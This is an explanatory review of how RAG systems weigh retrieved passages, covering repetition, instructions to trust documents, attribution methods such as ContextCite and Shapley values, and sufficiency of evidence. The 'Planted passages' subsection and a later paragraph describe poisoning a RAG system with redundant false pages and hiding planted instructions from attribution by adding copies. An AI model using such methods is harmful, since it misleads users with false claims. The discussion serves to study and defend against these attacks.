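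A passage's position may have little effect in practice. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that position mattered only marginally with real retrieval, because good retrievers rank misleading passages highly along with useful ones. More than 60% of queries had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten. A favoured position is therefore about as likely to help a misleading passage as a useful one, and arranging passages to suit a model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. Position may matter when passages are otherwise closely matched, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason one source dominates an answer.

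### Close wording and direct answers

Retrievers select passages by similarity, so a close match with the question's wording helps a passage get into the prompt. It is less clear whether the model then gives the passage more weight because of the match. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Chen, Zhang and Choi as showing that models prefer more relevant passages. But a passage can be relevant without sharing the question's wording, and one that repeats the wording often contains the answer too. A cleaner test would keep the claim fixed and change only its phrasing. For the question "When did the bridge open?", it could compare "the bridge opened in 1934" with "traffic first crossed in 1934".

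A passage that states an answer directly also has an advantage over vaguer ones, which offer the model no alternative answer. This may have happened with the Overview about Bob Marley's museum, where only one of the three cited pages, the Wikipedia article, gave exact years. Relying on the only passage that answers the question is often sensible, because a passage that omits the answer doesn't contradict it. It becomes a problem if the system then presents every cited page as confirming the answer.

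The side experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to testing this route. One passage stated the wrong answer directly, and the other three came from unrelated questions and contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one. On questions the models had answered correctly from memory, they switched to the wrong answer between 50% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. One direct statement was often enough to override a correct memory. But the other three passages were irrelevant rather than vague, and the experiment had no condition without them.

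Related passages can also weaken a wrong document's influence. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave models a document with an altered answer, either alone or with four others chosen for their similarity to the question. On questions GPT-4o could answer correctly without documents, it followed the wrong document 58% of the time when that document was alone and 38% when the other four were included. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 29% to 24%. Some of the added documents may have contained the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show what vague text alone would do. With the extra documents, Claude Opus also followed a correct document less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%.

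### Repetition

Repetition has the strongest evidence of the routes so far, at least when passages disagree. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations. One table might give a person one nationality and the other table another. Since the subjects were invented, the models could not settle the conflict from memory. The researchers then credited each table to an invented source and measured how the probability of an answer changed:

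$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

A positive source preference (SP) means that naming the sources moved the model towards answer *A*. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

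Repeating a social media claim reversed the preference for official sources. The researchers set a government table against the claim, which they presented in three ways. The last column gives the average shift towards the claim, compared with showing it once from one account.

| Social media claim | Accounts named | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables | Two | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables | One | 30.0 |
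| One table | Two | 6.2 |

Showing the same account's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second account with its own copy. Naming two accounts above a single table had little effect, and the models stayed with the government's answer. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. Because SP measures the probability of an answer, the 30-point shift is also a rise in token confidence, with no new evidence to justify it.

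Telling the models to assess the credibility of sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. In a test with one table supporting each claim and a third option, "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave that option less than 4% probability, even though only the source names gave a reason to prefer one claim. The models had to choose between short options with no room for reasoning, and a model that writes a full answer might report the conflict instead.

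Real copies are rarely identical. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested reworded copies on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model first answered from memory, then received up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. The documents were either distinct web passages or a language model's rewordings of a single passage. The table gives the share of answers that changed for a random subset of 200 questions.

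| Model | Distinct documents | Rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. The direction is the same in all four models, but the comparison may favour the rewordings. The average question in the data set has fewer than five documents on each side, so the distinct documents may have run out while rewordings were still available. When answers did change, distinct documents needed fewer passages to change them, about 1.3 to 1.5 on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for rewordings. The safer conclusion is that rewordings of one document can persuade a model about as well as independent documents can, although they should be much less persuasive.

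Repetition had less effect when the prompt began with one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and in Llama 3.1 70B the distinct documents kept more of their influence than the rewordings did. In smaller models, the rewordings sometimes still had more influence.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that supplying up to five exact or reworded copies of a document had almost no effect on correctness. The few significant changes were three or four percentage points, some up and some down. In *CUE-R* (2026), duplicating a passage changed whether an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly on at most 6.7% of 60 questions, although it did shift which evidence the model used. Every passage in the first study was a version of the same document, whereas the copies in Schuster and colleagues' experiment competed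 with another claim. That probably explains much of the difference between their results.

A long document often states a fact more than once, so duplicate evidence can come from a single document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 48 questions about long documents, selected because a second page repeats the needed fact. For about half the questions, the five retrieved pages included both the reference page and a page repeating the fact. In another data set, with 15 candidate passages per question, at least two candidates supported the same fact for 102 of 196 questions.

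### Counting one source three times

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence repeated passages can justify. Suppose that the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1934 and that both years are equally likely at first. Suppose also that each source favours the truth four to one, meaning that it is four times as likely to give a year if that year is right as if it is wrong. For passages reporting $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the odds on 1932 are:

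$$\text{odds} = \frac{P(1932)}{P(1934)} \times \frac{P(r_1 \mid 1932)}{P(r_1 \mid 1934)} \times \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, 1932)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, 1934)} \times \frac{P(r_3 \mid r_1, r_2, 1932)}{P(r_3 \mid r_1, r_2, 1934)}$$

If three independent sources all give 1932, each of the last three fractions is 4. The odds are 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%.

If the second and third passages are copies of the first, they will give 1932 whether or not it is true. Their fractions are therefore both 1, which leaves the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. A system that treats the copies as independent calculates a 1 in 65 chance of error, when the actual chance is 1 in 5. With five copies, its confidence would reach 99.9%, while the justified figure would still be 80%.

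The original bridge prompt had two passages for 1932 and one for 1934. The archive's report divides the odds on 1932 by four.

| Passages | All counted as independent | Copies counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Three for 1932 | 64 to 1 (98.5%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| Website and blog for 1932, archive for 1934 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

In the second row, double-counting makes even odds look like 80% support for the wrong year. An archive may well deserve more trust than a local history website, which would move the correct odds towards 1934.

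A blogger may also copy the website only half the time and otherwise consult an independent source of the same quality. The blog then gives 1932 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the website's 1932 is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. If two such blogs agree with the website, the odds that 1932 is right are 9 to 1, or 90%.

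Language models do not necessarily carry out this calculation, and the four-to-one ratio is invented, but the calculation gives a standard for judging the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. A second copy from the same account should not have changed the probability, but it changed it by 30 points on average. Discarding every agreeing passage as a duplicate would be the opposite mistake, because the system would then report 80% when three independent sources justified 98.5%. A system therefore has to check where the passages came from as well as whether they match.

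### Instructions to trust the documents

System designers often tell a model to answer from the retrieved passages, which discourages it from making things up but also gives a wrong passage more influence over the answer. The main experiment in *RAG-Stress* (October 2026) measures this second effect. Zhou and colleagues took questions with known answers and a passage supporting each answer, then edited one assertion in each passage so that the passage supported a specific wrong answer of the same type. In one case, a model correctly answered "Tomb Raider" from memory, and the edited passage supported "Uncharted", another video game.

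They tested each question under twelve conditions, which combined the original or edited passage, a strict or soft instruction, and an answer placed near the beginning, middle or end of the passage. The order of the documents stayed fixed. The strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one let the model use the documents when helpful but prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. In the "Tomb Raider" case, when given the edited passage, the model kept its answer under the soft instruction and switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

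The main result is the misleading rate (MR):

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ answered with the chosen wrong answer}}{\text{all questions in } K}$$

*K* contains only the questions the model answered correctly without retrieval. A response does not count as misled if it contains both the right and the wrong answer, or a different mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems on three question sets: TriviaQA-RC, HotpotQA and SearchQA. Averaged over systems and positions, the strict instruction raised MR by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. MR was higher under the strict instruction for every system at every position. These are the averages on TriviaQA-RC:

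| Systems | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or API models | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The direction of the effect is unsurprising, since the strict instruction told the models to follow even documents that looked mistaken. The size of the effect and the lack of any visible benefit are more informative. With unedited passages, average accuracy on TriviaQA-RC differed by half a point or less between the two instructions in each group. The side experiment also counted how often correct passages fixed answers that the two models had got wrong from memory. The strict instruction made no clear difference to that rate (70.4% against 72.4% for Llama 3 8B, and 73.0% against 72.9% for Qwen3 8B), but it raised the rate of harmful switches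 by 14.0 and 9.7 points respectively.

The position results are weaker. MR averaged over all systems was highest when the wrong answer came at the end of the passage and lowest when it came in the middle. A paired check with two models confirmed only that MR was higher for the end than for the other two positions under the strict instruction.

Several checks support the instruction effect. It persisted when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions for two models, and it appeared in all 15 systems on English and Chinese medical questions. Human reviewers approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 edits, and leaving out the rejected ones slightly increased the gap. The comparison between groups of systems is less reliable, because each system has its own set *K*. A single correct answer from memory may have been a lucky guess, so MR does not always measure the loss of firm knowledge. Every passage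 in the MR test had a planted error, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary retrieval misleads people.

### When following a document is right

In the earlier *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues measured the same conflict by testing six models on more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. When a model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, the model adopted the document's answer 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. When only the document was right, the models followed it 79% to 90% of the time. The newest commercial models in *RAG-Stress* were misled less often, but the two studies' questions, edits and prompts differ too much to show how far models have improved.

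The models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when it was far from their own or when they had given their own answer a high probability. In one example, GPT-4o gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 20 mg from memory, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency offers some protection against absurd errors in documents, but much less against plausible ones.

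A strong tendency to follow documents can still improve accuracy overall. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with a correct document. With a wrong document, it kept a correct answer from memory 32.7% of the time, so its accuracy would be about 0.467 × 0.327, or 15%, if memory and document errors are independent. If a share *d* of documents is correct, then:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.94d + 0.15(1 - d)$$

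With retrieved documents, accuracy would exceed the 46.7% the model gets from memory alone once about 40% of the documents are correct. If 90% were correct, accuracy would be about 86%, but on about 3% of all questions the model would replace a correct answer with a false one from the document. The improvement in overall accuracy hides those cases, so the misleading rate covers only questions the model already had right.

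Whether a model should follow retrieved documents depends on how often they are right on the questions people actually ask. On recent news, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time from memory and 97% with a correct document, so deferring to documents there loses few correct answers. On well-known facts, the model is more often right from memory, so wrong documents can replace more correct answers. An instruction to defer equally on all questions does not account for this difference.

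### Planted passages

Someone who wants a RAG system to repeat a false claim can exploit the same weaknesses. The claim has to reach the prompt and then outweigh the other text there, and neither step requires good evidence. Naphade warns that redundant versions of a claim could be enough to change a model's answer. Germain's invented hot-dog contest shows that even one page can be enough when no reliable source covers the subject.

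The experiments overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers put the false passage in the prompt themselves, whereas an outsider must first get the retriever to select it. If a planted passage reached the prompt for 10% of queries and the model then adopted its claim 30% of the time, the claim would appear in 3% of answers. On obscure subjects, the passage could reach the prompt much more often because there are few competing pages.

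## Measuring how much an answer depends on each source

A tester can measure how much an answer depends on a passage by deleting the passage from the prompt and checking how much the model's confidence in that answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem of measuring this dependence "context attribution" and distinguishes text that caused a statement from text that supports it. For example, a passage that the model misread may have caused a false statement that nothing in the prompt supports.

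The tester keeps the question and the original answer fixed, removes one or more passages from the prompt, and has the model compute the probability of that same answer given the shorter prompt. If the model wrote a new answer instead, the wording might also change, making it harder to isolate the effect of removing the passages.

Measuring stated confidence takes a separate call to the model, with the original answer added to the shorter prompt. ContextCite and the other attribution methods below use the answer's probability, so their published results don't show whether a stated confidence of 95% would change.

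### The bridge example

Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.2 with no passages and 0.1 with only the archive's passage. The probability is 0.9 whenever the prompt contains the website, the blog or both. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of "1932" when the prompt contains the set of passages *S*, and let *N* be the full set of *k* passages.

Leave-one-out removal deletes each passage in turn:

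$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes *k* + 1 model calls, or four here. All three scores are zero. Deleting only the website or only the blog leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other still supports the answer. Deleting only the archive changes nothing either. A tester who stopped here would conclude that no passage mattered, although the probability is only 0.2 when all three are deleted.

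*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) subtracts log-probabilities instead, which also gives zeros here. In other cases, the two scales can rank falls in probability differently. A fall from 0.01 to 0.001 is larger on the log scale than a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, though it matters far less to a user.

Testing each passage alone does reveal the copies' influence. The website and the blog each raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the archive lowers it to 0.1. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, 2025) use single-passage prompts to judge how useful each passage is. They note that a passage can help a model answer correctly without containing the answer, by prompting it to recall something from memory. An influential passage therefore does not necessarily support the answer.

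Group removal deletes related passages together. Deleting the website and the blog lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.1. This drop of 0.8 is larger than the 0.7 from deleting all the passages, because the remaining passage supports 1934. With *g* groups, the method needs *g* + 1 calls, or three here.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In this case, the tester imagines adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each passage makes when it arrives:

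$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k - |S| - 1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Three passages can be added in six orders. The website comes first in two of them and adds 0.7 each time. In one order it comes after the archive but before the blog, and adds 0.8. In the other three it comes after the blog and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 6, or about 0.367, and the blog's is the same. The archive subtracts 0.1 in the two orders in which it comes first, so its value is about −0.033.

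The three values sum to 0.7, the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the same property to divide credit among retrievers. Computing exact Shapley values requires the model to score every subset of passages. This takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> calls for *k* passages, so three passages need 8 calls, six need 64 and ten need 1,024.

Shapley values show that the website and the blog matter, but make each look like only a moderate contributor. If there were five copies of the 1932 claim instead of two, each would score only about 0.14. If the tester treats the website and the blog as one source before calculating, the combined source scores 0.75 and the archive scores −0.05.

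### ContextCite's linear model

ContextCite avoids scoring every subset. It deletes random sets of passages or sentences, keeping each item with a probability of one half, and records the probability *p* of the original answer each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of that answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if item *i* is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, *b* is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the item's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that most statements depended on only a few sentences, so a small number of random prompts was usually enough. In one example they used 32 calls for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99.

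The bridge example has only eight possible prompts, so a tester can fit the model to all of them. Before LASSO shrinks them slightly, the weights are 1.99 for the website, 1.99 for the blog and −0.20 for the archive.

| Method | Website | Blog | Archive | Calls for *k* passages | Calls here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | *k* + 1 | 4 |
| Group removal | 0.8 for the pair | 0.8 for the pair | 0 | *g* + 1 | 3 |
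| Shapley values | 0.367 | 0.367 | −0.033 | 2<sup>*k*</sup> | 8 |
| Linear fit (log-odds) | 1.99 | 1.99 | −0.20 | Often 32 | 8 |

The linear fit also predicts poorly here. It predicts that deleting the website alone will lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but the probability falls only to 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this problem when many items contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few random prompts to check the fit.

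None of these calculations can distinguish a copy from independent confirmation. If the blogger had found 1932 in a separate record, the model could have produced the same eight probabilities. Before running the test, someone has to establish where the passages came from by checking shared wording, publication dates, links and credits.

### Copies in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* measured how often repeated copies of a fact hide a model's dependence on it. The researchers gave models six pages from a long document, with the needed fact stated in at least two places. They covered the benchmark's reference location with a grey box, then covered every location they had found. For the text-only model, they replaced the hidden lines with the word "masked". The table includes only questions the model had answered correctly with nothing hidden.

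| Model | Questions | Still correct without the reference location | Still correct without any known location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the smaller deletion but not after the larger one. A test that removed only the reference location would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. The samples are small, and two of the models, InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, failed a validity check set in advance. In most of the cases that failed the check, however, the fact was still visible somewhere in the input, which would make the measured effect too small.

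ContextCite split the credit among copies of a fact in the same documents. The best-ranked block at the reference location came 13th on average when the fact had a copy, and between 2nd and 3rd when it had none. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single uncopied block. A user who read only the top of the ranking could therefore miss the fact that determined the answer.

The researchers also tried to find copies automatically. A model wrote down the fact, searched for matching text and checked each candidate. Deleting the resulting sets had 78% of the extra effect of deleting the hand-annotated sets. The detector missed almost half of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it accepted were wrong. A simpler rule, which deleted every block containing the key words or figures, removed the answer at least as effectively but deleted three times as much of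 the page.

Passages can be grouped for deletion by the fact they state or by their origin. Deleting every passage that gives 1932 tests whether the answer depends on the retrieved claim at all, while deleting the website and its copies tests whether it depends on one source. In the bridge example, both tests delete the same passages. If a newspaper had independently reported 1932, the second test would leave it in the prompt, and the model would have a legitimate basis for still answering 1932.

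### Published accuracy and cost

According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the calls can run in parallel. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested how many random prompts ContextCite needs on 500 simple lookup questions. With 8 prompts, it found the right item 82.8% of the time for Llama 3 and 80.8% for Mistral. With 64, it scored 100% for both. Exact text matching would also have scored 100%, so the test mainly shows that 8 prompts are too few.

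A harder test used planted instructions, such as a sentence in a Wikipedia article that told the model to change its answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Some of the test sets were small, including one with 20 examples and one with 22. An attacker might keep the planted text from ranking high by adding several copies, because the copies would share the credit.

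Liu, Kandpal and Raffel sped up leave-one-out removal in three ways. They reused calculations for the text before each deletion, scored the large model's answer with a smaller model from the same family, and deleted whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences. On HotpotQA, scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter version. Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out removal more than 300 times faster in some cases, so that it took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer.

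They measured accuracy mainly by agreement with full leave-one-out removal, so the faster version also fails to detect reliance on copied information. They also found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of deleting a paragraph and the summed effects of deleting its sentences. In the bridge example, deleting the pair together has an effect of 0.8, but the effects of deleting each one alone sum to 0. The high correlation probably means that HotpotQA paragraphs seldom repeat the needed fact. When copies are in different paragraphs, each paragraph may score near zero, and the shortcut may discard them all before testing any sentences.

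### Attention weights and citations

Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Collecting them takes little extra compute, since the model calculates them anyway. But a high weight shows only that a layer took information from a passage. Later layers may amplify or discard that information, so the weight doesn't measure the passage's effect on the answer.

In the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that attention split credit across overlapping passages. Deleting the pieces with the most attention lowered the answer's probability less than deleting those with the least, which is the opposite of what would happen if attention measured dependence.

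The model's own citations are also weak evidence of what an answer depends on, because the model can attach a citation to a claim it produced from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by changing a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. It classified the claim as coming from the passages if the answer changed to the new value, and from memory if the model repeated the original value.

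By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The cited passages could not have supplied the original value, because the researchers had replaced it everywhere. There were only 35 to 70 memory claims per model, but the citation rates show no sign that models cite less when they answer from memory.

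### What removal gets wrong

Deleting text can damage the prompt as well as remove evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Charlie followed by one that begins with "He". Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" seems to refer to John, who appears in an earlier sentence. Deleting the question disrupts the answer even more, so a removal test can attribute the answer mostly to the question when the evidence is in a passage. Deletion also moves later passages forward, which may change the answer if the model is sensitive to position.

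A useful control is to delete unrelated text of the same length. In *One Fact, Many Places*, hiding random lines of the same total area had an effect of 3.7 to 10.1 percentage points. A small change after deleting a real source could therefore be noise.

Keeping the answer fixed while deleting passages can also hide its dependence on a source. Suppose the answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932. It is 94 years old." Even with every passage deleted, the model can calculate the age from the first sentence, so a test of the second sentence alone would find no source for it.

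A more serious problem is that when a tester deletes a passage, the model may supply the same fact from memory, even if it had relied on the passage before. Abbas and colleagues classified claims as coming from memory or from passages, then checked whether removal scores could separate the two groups. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.67 for leave-one-out and 0.62 to 0.75 for deleting all the passages. ContextCite scored 0.51, close to chance, on the one model they tried it on.

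Changing a fact in the sources forces the model to choose between two values. In the bridge example, a tester could replace 1932 with 1928 in both the website and the blog. If the answer changed to 1928, it depended on those sources, even if the model could also produce 1932 without them. The *RAG-Stress* edits used a similar conflict between passages and memory. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. A model's ability to recall a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer came from memory or from the passages.

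Alteration tests can understate how much an answer depends on a source. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5 7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. An implausible edit may make a model reject a passage it would normally follow. In an earlier version of the experiment, they left the old values in passage titles, which roughly doubled the apparent use of memory. Removal tests carry the same risk if a title or caption still contains the answer.

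### Reading a result

Heavy dependence on one source can be appropriate. If the city archive holds the construction records and no other passage gives a date, an answer of 1934 should depend almost entirely on the archive. A large attribution score therefore doesn't show that the source is unreliable. An answer may also lack broad support even when a source's score is zero.

A model's confidence should fall when the tester removes the only independent support for its answer, and high confidence that does not fall is a warning sign. In the bridge example, under the earlier four-to-one assumption and with the copy counted once, the justified probability of 1932 is 50% with all three passages and 20% with only the archive. A model that states 95% at first and 30% after the removal is overconfident, but its confidence responds to the evidence. A model that still states 95% is a greater concern,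 because the only remaining passage contradicts its answer.

Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check for copies left in the prompt and run the question with no passages. Steady confidence may be justified if the model is usually right from memory on similar questions. Here, the model gives "1932" a probability of only 0.2 without passages, so memory does not justify 95% either. The model may write 95% by default.

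If a blog copies a website, and the model's stated confidence falls when the tester deletes only the blog, the model has probably counted the copy as additional evidence.

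## How answers come to claim more than the evidence says

Deleting passages shows which ones affected the answer, but an answer can depend on the right source and still claim more than that source supports. This happens in at least four ways, which the invented examples below illustrate.

| Mismatch | The passages | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory fills a gap | Give the bridge's opening year but no designer | "Anna Berg designed the bridge" |
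| A hedge disappears | "The bridge probably opened in 1932" | "The bridge opened in 1932" |
| The scope widens | "In one trial, 40 adults who walked daily lost weight" | "Walking makes people lose weight" |
| The citation comes late | Passage 1 mentions a flood in 1934 | "The bridge opened in 1934 [1]", with the year recalled from memory |

Comparing the answer with the passages reveals the missing designer, the lost "probably" and the wider claim. It also reveals the late citation, but only because passage 1 is about a flood. If the model had generated 1934 from memory and then cited the city archive, the comparison would reveal no error.

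### When the passages lack the answer

Retrievers often return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant but doesn't include the laboratory's name.

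At Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turned this distinction into a definition:

$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

*Q* is the question, *C* is the retrieved text, and *A'* can be any answer, right or wrong. A system can apply the definition to live questions because it requires no reference answer. Because *A'* can be wrong, sufficient passages can be false. In the bridge example, the local history website is sufficient by itself, although it gives the wrong year. Adding the archive makes the prompt insufficient, because the passages then give two answers and no way to choose between them. Passages are also insufficient if the reader has to invent a link. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born.

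Annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, judging whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question without seeing reference answers or model responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. A simple rule that checked whether the passages contained the reference answer agreed with 81%. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label three larger question sets. Passages were sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the supporting web pages, but for only about 45% in Musique and 44% in HotpotQA, which both require combining facts.

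The hand-labelled pairs show most clearly what models do without enough evidence. These are the results, in per cent, for the roughly 52 questions with insufficient passages. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 79 |
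| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 40 |

Every model declined to answer at least half the time when the passages were insufficient, so these models, all from 2024, often detected the gap. When they answered anyway, four of the five were wrong more than 70% of the time. With sufficient passages, the same models answered 3% to 25% of the questions incorrectly. Each question accounts for almost two percentage points in the table, so the order of the models is only rough.

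Joren and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion, from the larger question sets, that models without sufficient passages answer wrongly more often than they decline, especially when a question requires several steps. The reverse was true on the hand-labelled pairs, so which outcome is more common evidently depends on the questions.

Retrieval made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the prompt may raise a model's confidence. But some of the drop is desirable, since a model can answer more questions when the passages contain the answers. Gemini's 100% is also unusual, and may reflect the question set, FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time.

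In a more alarming comparison, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the first figure covers the whole question set, while the second covers only the questions with insufficient passages, which are probably harder. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the passages may not account for all of it.

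### Why some insufficient passages still help

On the larger question sets, the commercial models correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions or on which of two bands has more members. In other cases the passages supplied part of the answer. One question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to add the role from memory. Passages can also show which reading of an ambiguous question makes sense. A few cases were labelling errors.

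Joren and colleagues believe that memory alone explains most of the correct answers that models gave when the passages were insufficient, although some remained after they removed the questions that the models had answered correctly without passages. Declining every question with insufficient passages would therefore discard many correct answers, so practical abstention rules combine sufficiency with other signals.

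Answers built partly from passages and partly from memory are hard to cite accurately. In the television example, a citation after the sentence would be correct for the film but wrong for the role, and the reader couldn't tell which part came from the passage.

### Declining at the wrong times

Models can also err in the other direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first used repeated sampling to establish which questions a small model could answer from memory. They then gave it ten passages that resembled the question, with or without one that contained the answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese questions, the results in per cent were:

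| Passages | Declined | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 41.1 |
| Ten without the answer | 36.3 | 16.8 |
| Nine without the answer, one with it | 0 | 86.3 |

The model's refusals depended little on whether it could answer from memory. The published rates imply that, when given ten useless passages, it declined about 36% of the questions it could answer that way and about 37% of those it could not.

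Retrieval made Claude and Gemini decline fewer questions and Qwen decline more. This is partly because, without passages, Claude declined most questions and Qwen almost none. One possible explanation for both results is that, when the prompt contains passages, whether a model answers depends more on how promising the passages look than on what the model learned in training. Neither study tests this directly, and their models, questions and prompts differ.

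Whether the useless passages made the remaining answers overconfident depends on how one measures confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested a Llama model on English questions. When they measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 to 0.192. When they asked the model to state a single confidence level, the score improved from 0.445 to 0.139. Both calculations leave out the questions the model declined, so the figures from before and after the passages were added cover different sets of answers.

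*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), a more recent preprint, argues that the sufficiency of evidence cannot be judged one passage at a time. Suppose a user asks where a bridge's designer was born. One passage says that Anna Berg designed the bridge, and another says that Berg was born in Oslo. The second passage alone gives a birthplace but doesn't connect Berg to the bridge.

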